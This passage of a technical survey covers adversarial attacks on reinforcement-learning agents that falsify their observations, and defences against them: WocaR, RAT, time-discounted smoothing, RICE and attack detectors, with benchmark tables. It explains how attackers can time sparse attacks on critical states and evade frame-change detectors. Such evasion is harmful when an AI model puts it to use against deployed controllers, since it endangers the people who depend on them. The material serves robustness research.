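This test also measures something slightly different from true criticality. The agent's own actions led to its death, so random actions at that point might have done no worse, and true criticality could be low. The score can still be high if the agent has learned that similar situations are usually important, so it may be a useful warning of danger even where it poorly estimates the loss from a random action.

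The same method could calibrate RAT's weights, with the attacker's success in place of the agent's reward:

$$c_{\text{att}}(t,n)=P(\text{success}\mid\text{attack at every step})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{no attack from }t\text{ to }t+n-1).$$

An experimenter would choose moments from the whole range of $h$, save the simulator's state at each one, and run the attack from there many times with and without the pause. At success rates near 50%, 100 runs of each kind would give the difference in success rate a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Testing 200 moments at a single value of $n$ would take 40,000 partial episodes. If the measured losses rise with $h$, the weights identify moments when the attack matters. If the losses don't rise with $h$, the weights may still help training by directing the attacker to states where it has more to learn.

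## Using critical states to make agents more robust

Defenders can also use state weights, by training the victim to act more steadily in the states that matter most. The victim's policy is then no longer fixed. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, by Liang, Sun and colleagues, presents a method of this kind called WocaR, which also trains the victim to avoid situations where an attack could do great harm.

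### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

WocaR estimates how much reward the victim would keep if an attacker disturbed every step. Assume that the victim always picks the same action for a given observation, and let $A_{\text{adv}}(s)$ be the set of actions that some permitted disturbance can provoke in $s$. The worst-attack action value satisfies

$$\underline Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a').$$

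This is the same worst case that Zhang and colleagues defined, written in terms of provoked actions instead of false observations. The formula has a minimum where ordinary Q-learning has a maximum, so a network can learn $\underline Q$ from stored transitions in much the same way, without a trained attacker or extra episodes.

Finding $A_{\text{adv}}$ exactly would require checking every permitted disturbance. WocaR instead bounds the network's outputs to get a set that contains $A_{\text{adv}}$ and perhaps some extra actions. It takes the minimum value over this set, so loose bounds can make it too pessimistic but not too optimistic. For example, suppose three actions have worst-attack values of 8, 5 and −10, and disturbances can make the agent choose only the first two. The correct minimum is 5, but if loose bounds add the third action to the set, the estimate drops to −10.

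The victim's training loss has three parts: its usual loss, a term that favours actions with a high $\underline Q$, and a weighted regulariser. In the paper's example of the second part, two routes home earn the same reward, but one passes close to a bomb, and a small disturbance there would be disastrous. The regulariser is

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\frac1N\sum_t w(s_t)\max_{\tilde s\in B(s_t)}\mathrm{Dist}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big),\qquad w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

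During training, Liang and colleagues penalise the victim for changing its behaviour when its observation changes slightly, and the penalty is larger in states with a high weight. A state's weight is the gap between the values of its best and worst actions, the same measure Torrey and Taylor used for teaching. In the highest-weight state they found in Pong, the ball was close to the agent's paddle.

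The gap in action values is more useful to a defender than to an attacker. An attacker may waste attacks on high-weight states where no disturbance can change the action. In the defender's regulariser, the distance is zero in those states, so the weight has no effect. However, the regulariser ignores which action replaces the right one. If the action values are 10, 9.9 and 2, it penalises a harmless shift from the first action to the second as heavily as a shift to the third.

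### What the weight adds

Liang and colleagues removed $w(s)$ from WocaR in the HalfCheetah task and compared the two versions under four attacks. Their charts show that the weight made the agent more robust, especially against the trained attackers SA-RL and PA-AD. Adding the weight to SA-PPO, a defence that smooths the policy equally in all states, also helped. But WocaR without the weight still did about as well as the competing defences or better, which means that much of its robustness comes from other parts of the method.

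Part of the gain may come from a change in the regulariser's overall strength, as in RAT's ablation, because the published regulariser does not scale the weights to a fixed average. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the strength of the smoothing automatically during training. Giving both versions this adjustment would make the comparison fairer.

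The complete method did well in four Atari games. The table shows average scores when the PA-AD attack could change each pixel by up to 3/255 at every step. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN also smooth the victim's outputs but do not estimate a worst-attack value.

| Game | No defence | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.0 | 18.7 | 13.2 | 19.7 |
| BankHeist | 102 | 489 | 508 | 754 |
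| Freeway | 4.7 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| RoadRunner | 203 | 5,516 | 1,290 | 8,239 |

WocaR's lead is clearest in BankHeist. In Pong and Freeway it is smaller than the standard deviation of the scores.

### Training against an attacker

The main alternative, alternating training (ATLA), repeatedly trains the attacker against a fixed victim and then the victim against the fixed attacker. Training the attacker takes extra episodes. WocaR needed about half as many training steps as ATLA in three of four robot tasks.

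The attacker's strength is hard to set. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), overly strong attacks can make the task unsolvable and leave the victim with nothing to learn from, while weak attacks fail to make the victim robust. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trains the attacker at full strength but gradually increases the disturbances while the victim trains, and describes this schedule as important for convergence.

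Bai and colleagues combined RAT with both approaches. In RAT-ATLA, training alternates between the victim and a RAT attacker, while RAT-WocaR follows WocaR and needs no trained attacker. In Faucet Close, RAT-WocaR earned an average reward of 2,052 under three attacks, compared with 825 for ATLA-PPO, the standard alternating method. In Faucet Open, RAT-ATLA earned 465 and ATLA-PPO earned 522, so training against a RAT attacker did not help there.

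The Faucet Close comparison changes the training method as well as adding RAT, so the difference does not measure RAT's contribution. Comparing RAT-WocaR with plain WocaR would measure it. An average over attacks can also hide a weakness. An agent that earns a reward of 3,000 under two attacks and nothing under a third averages 2,000, but an attacker would use the third.

Agents trained against one kind of disturbance often remain vulnerable to others. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tested this on a simulated car that incurs a cost for unsafe behaviour. Under random disturbances, an ordinary agent had a cost of 48, while adversarially trained agents had costs of 0.1 to 15. A learned attack with disturbances of the same size raised the trained agents' costs to between 65 and 72.

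### Protecting the early steps

A defender may not know what an attacker wants the victim to do. Yamabe and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any goal. Let $G$ be the attacker's average gain in reward from disturbing the victim, with step $t$ weighted by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, and let $\bar R$ be the largest reward the attacker can get in one step. If $\tilde\pi$ is the disturbed victim's behaviour and $d_t^\pi$ the undisturbed occupancy at step $t$, then

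$$\frac{G^2}{2\bar R^2}\le\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d_t^{\pi}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

(The paper defines the gain as a discounted sum instead of an average. For a sum, the bound can fail unless $(1-\gamma)^3$ replaces $1-\gamma$.)

The factor $\gamma^t$ makes early changes in behaviour count more, because an action at step $t$ affects only the rewards from then on, whose discounted sum is at most $\gamma^t\bar R/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this limit is 37% as high at step 100 as at step 0. Even without discounting, an early mistake in an episode of fixed length has more time to take effect. But the limit does not show which steps are critical, since a late ball in Pong is worth as much as an early one.

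Yamabe and colleagues therefore smooth the policy with a weight of $\gamma^t$ at step $t$, so every episode has the same trajectory weight vector, $(1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots)$. They compared this defence with others on ten robot-arm tasks. For five of those tasks, the table gives the attacker's average reward under the most successful of six attacks, so lower numbers mean better protection.

| Task | No defence | ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO | SA-PPO | Time-discounted |
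|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window-close | 4,505 | 4,270 | 575 | 485 | 482 |
| Drawer-close | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,867 | 4 | 4,860 |
| Faucet-close | 3,409 | 4,108 | 2,829 | 1,559 | 1,789 |
| Handle-press-side | 4,726 | 4,302 | 3,042 | 1,888 | 1,928 |
| Door-unlock | 3,421 | 3,277 | 1,073 | 787 | 691 |

Time-discounted smoothing protected agents about as well as SA-PPO's uniform smoothing in nine of the ten tasks, but it gave no protection in drawer-close.

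The time-discounted agents' advantage over the SA-PPO agents is in performance without an attack, where they earned more reward in all ten tasks, by 28.2% on average. The median gain is only about 13%, and the largest, 96.5%, came in drawer-close. In that task, SA-PPO training halved the agent's normal reward but stopped the attack, while the time-discounted agent kept its reward and remained vulnerable. Without this task, the average gain is about 21%.

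WocaR gave weaker protection than SA-PPO in all ten tasks. Its weights may be the reason, since they measure how much reward the victim could lose in each state. An attacker who wants a car to slow down at a particular crossing can succeed in states where the victim loses little reward, and WocaR hardly smooths the policy there. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, because the two defences differ in other ways and may smooth with different overall strength.

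### Practising critical states

A defender can also let the agent practise in states where mistakes have serious consequences. *RICE* does this, without an attacker, for agents whose training has stalled. With a set probability, a training episode begins at a critical state. To find one, the algorithm runs the current agent for an episode and uses a version of StateMask to identify the most critical state. It then resets the simulator to that state. All other episodes begin at the usual start, because training only from critical states led to overfitting. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which encourages it to explore.

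In tests on four simulated robots and four applications, including driving and network defence, RICE improved agents more than restarting from randomly chosen states did. This suggests that the choice of state matters.

RICE simplifies StateMask by assuming that a random action is never better, on average, than following the agent's policy. The mask can then be trained to maximise the return plus a bonus for each random action. This brings back the weakness that Cheng and colleagues found in return-maximising masks, which can overlook the states where an agent plays worst, even though a stalled agent most needs to practise those states.

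RICE also looks for critical states only in the agent's own episodes. An attacker can push the agent into states that it would never reach by itself, so to prepare for attacks, a defender would have to search episodes played under attack as well.

### States that the weights miss

Protecting only high-weight states can leave an agent open to attack through other states. In the worked example with four states, the victim earns 13 without attacks. With one attack, the attacker does best in $s_3$. With two, it diverts the victim from $s_2$ to $D$ and attacks again there. Suppose a defender ranks the states on the undisturbed path by the loss from one attack and makes the victim immune in $s_1$ and $s_3$. The attacker can still carry out the two-attack plan, because it uses only $s_2$ and $D$.

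| Attacks available | Victim's return, no protection | $s_1$ and $s_3$ protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

The defence fully protects the agent against one attack per episode but gives no protection against two, so testing with only one would make the agent seem more robust than it is.

WocaR's weight can have the same gap. With ordinary action values, both actions in $s_2$ lead to a return of 10, so $w(s_2)=0$ and the regulariser has no effect there. With worst-attack values, moving to $s_3$ is worth 6 and moving to $D$ is worth 0, so the weight is 6. WocaR already learns worst-attack values, so using them for the weights would add little computation. The training data would still need to include $D$, which an undisturbed victim never visits.

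Worst-attack values assume an attack at every step, which is too pessimistic if the attacker can afford only a few. In the example, a victim offered a safe alternative worth 5 should refuse it when facing one attack, because it can still earn 9. A victim trained to expect constant attacks would accept, since it expects to earn 0 otherwise. WocaR's estimate could take the number of attacks left, $k$, into account:

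$$\underline Q_k(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\min\Big\{\underline Q_k\big(s',\pi(s')\big),\;\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline Q_{k-1}(s',a')\Big\}.$$

This is the attacker's exact recursion from earlier, restricted to the actions a disturbance can make the agent take. The network would need $k$ as an extra input, and the defender would have to guess the attacker's budget.

Some evidence from a different problem suggests that the guess need not be exact. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains agents against an attacker who falsifies the rewards at 40% of steps. Training with an attack budget of 1 also gave some protection against budgets of 3 and 5. This result may not carry over to false observations, which mislead an agent about its current state rather than about which actions are good.

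*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* shows that avoiding dangerous states can make the timing of an attack irrelevant. In its grid example, the defended agent takes a path between two unsafe regions and earns the best possible return of 3 even under the strongest attack. Many tasks have no such path. For example, a car turning left has to cross the junction.

### Changes larger than the defence expects

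WocaR and SA-DQN prepare the victim for false observations close to the true one, but SHIFT, Sun and colleagues' diffusion-guided attack, can move or remove objects in the image. SHIFT also uses WocaR's state weight, $w(s_t)$, to decide when to attack. At each step, it compares this weight with those of all earlier states, and attacks if the weight is in the top 25% and it has attacked in fewer than 25% of the steps so far. This keeps the attack within its budget without a fixed threshold.

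The table shows average rewards over ten runs when the attacker altered at most a quarter of the frames. DMBP is a defence that reconstructs the true image from recent observations.

| Environment | DQN, no attack | DQN | WocaR-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 | −9.8 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 19.6 | 26.8 | 31.0 |
| Doom | 75.4 | 55.0 | −38.4 | 65.4 |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 20.8 | 20.7 | 22.8 |

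In Pong, WocaR lost every point, although it won nearly every point when PA-AD made small changes to every frame. WocaR helped only in Freeway. In Doom, it looks worse than no defence, but the standard deviation of 202 makes that comparison unreliable.

More smoothing would not solve this problem. A Pong agent has to respond when the ball moves, so it cannot ignore a false image in which the ball has moved. It needs other information to recognise the image as false. DMBP uses earlier frames, which probably explains its better results. DMBP's average reward in Pong fell from −0.6 when 15% of frames were attacked to −14.0 when all were attacked.

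These figures come from SHIFT-O, the version that shows the victim the true image between attacks. The other version, SHIFT-I, did more damage in most tests, but it also shows generated images between attacks to keep the deception consistent. Its "25%" counts only the images designed to provoke a bad action, so SHIFT-I does not test the effect of rare disturbances. Sun and colleagues did not compare their attack timing with random timing, so the results do not show how much WocaR's weight helped the attacker.

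### Detecting rare attacks

A defender who cannot prevent an attack may still detect it. Suppose a detector flags 30% of disturbed frames and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. In a normal episode of 1,000 steps, it raises about 10 false alarms. If an attacker disturbs every step, it raises about 300 alarms, an obvious sign of an attack. If the attacker disturbs only 25 steps, it raises about 17, which could be chance.

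If all 25 attacks fall on the 50 most critical steps, a defender can watch only those steps. They would average 0.5 alarms in a normal episode and about 8 in the attacked one. Concentrating on critical states therefore makes the attacker much easier to detect, provided the defender ranks states similarly. With only three attacks, those steps would average about 1.4 alarms, so the attack would usually go unnoticed.

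Published tests do not settle how well this would work. In tests by He and colleagues on 1,000 disturbed states from each attack, their own attack largely evaded two detectors that judge each state separately. Sun and colleagues tested two detectors that measure how much the image changes from one step to the next. In Freeway, both caught all attacks with pixel changes of up to 15/255 but missed the SHIFT attack. A third detector, trained to recognise generated images, caught over 95% of ordinary generated images but less than 5% of SHIFT's.

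None of these tests varied how often the attacker struck or included information about critical states in the detector's input. Sun and colleagues tested the two change detectors only on attacks at every step, and one of the detectors raises an alarm only after unusual changes at three steps in a row. A single false frame causes at most two, one when it appears and one when the true image returns, so this detector would miss an attacker who disturbs only isolated frames, however large the disturbances.

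The defender also has to use observations that may be false to decide which states are critical. If an attacker removes a pedestrian from the camera image, the road looks clear and the gap between action values may be small, so the detector might turn off when it is most needed. Judging criticality from earlier frames or a separate sensor would make this weakness harder to exploit.
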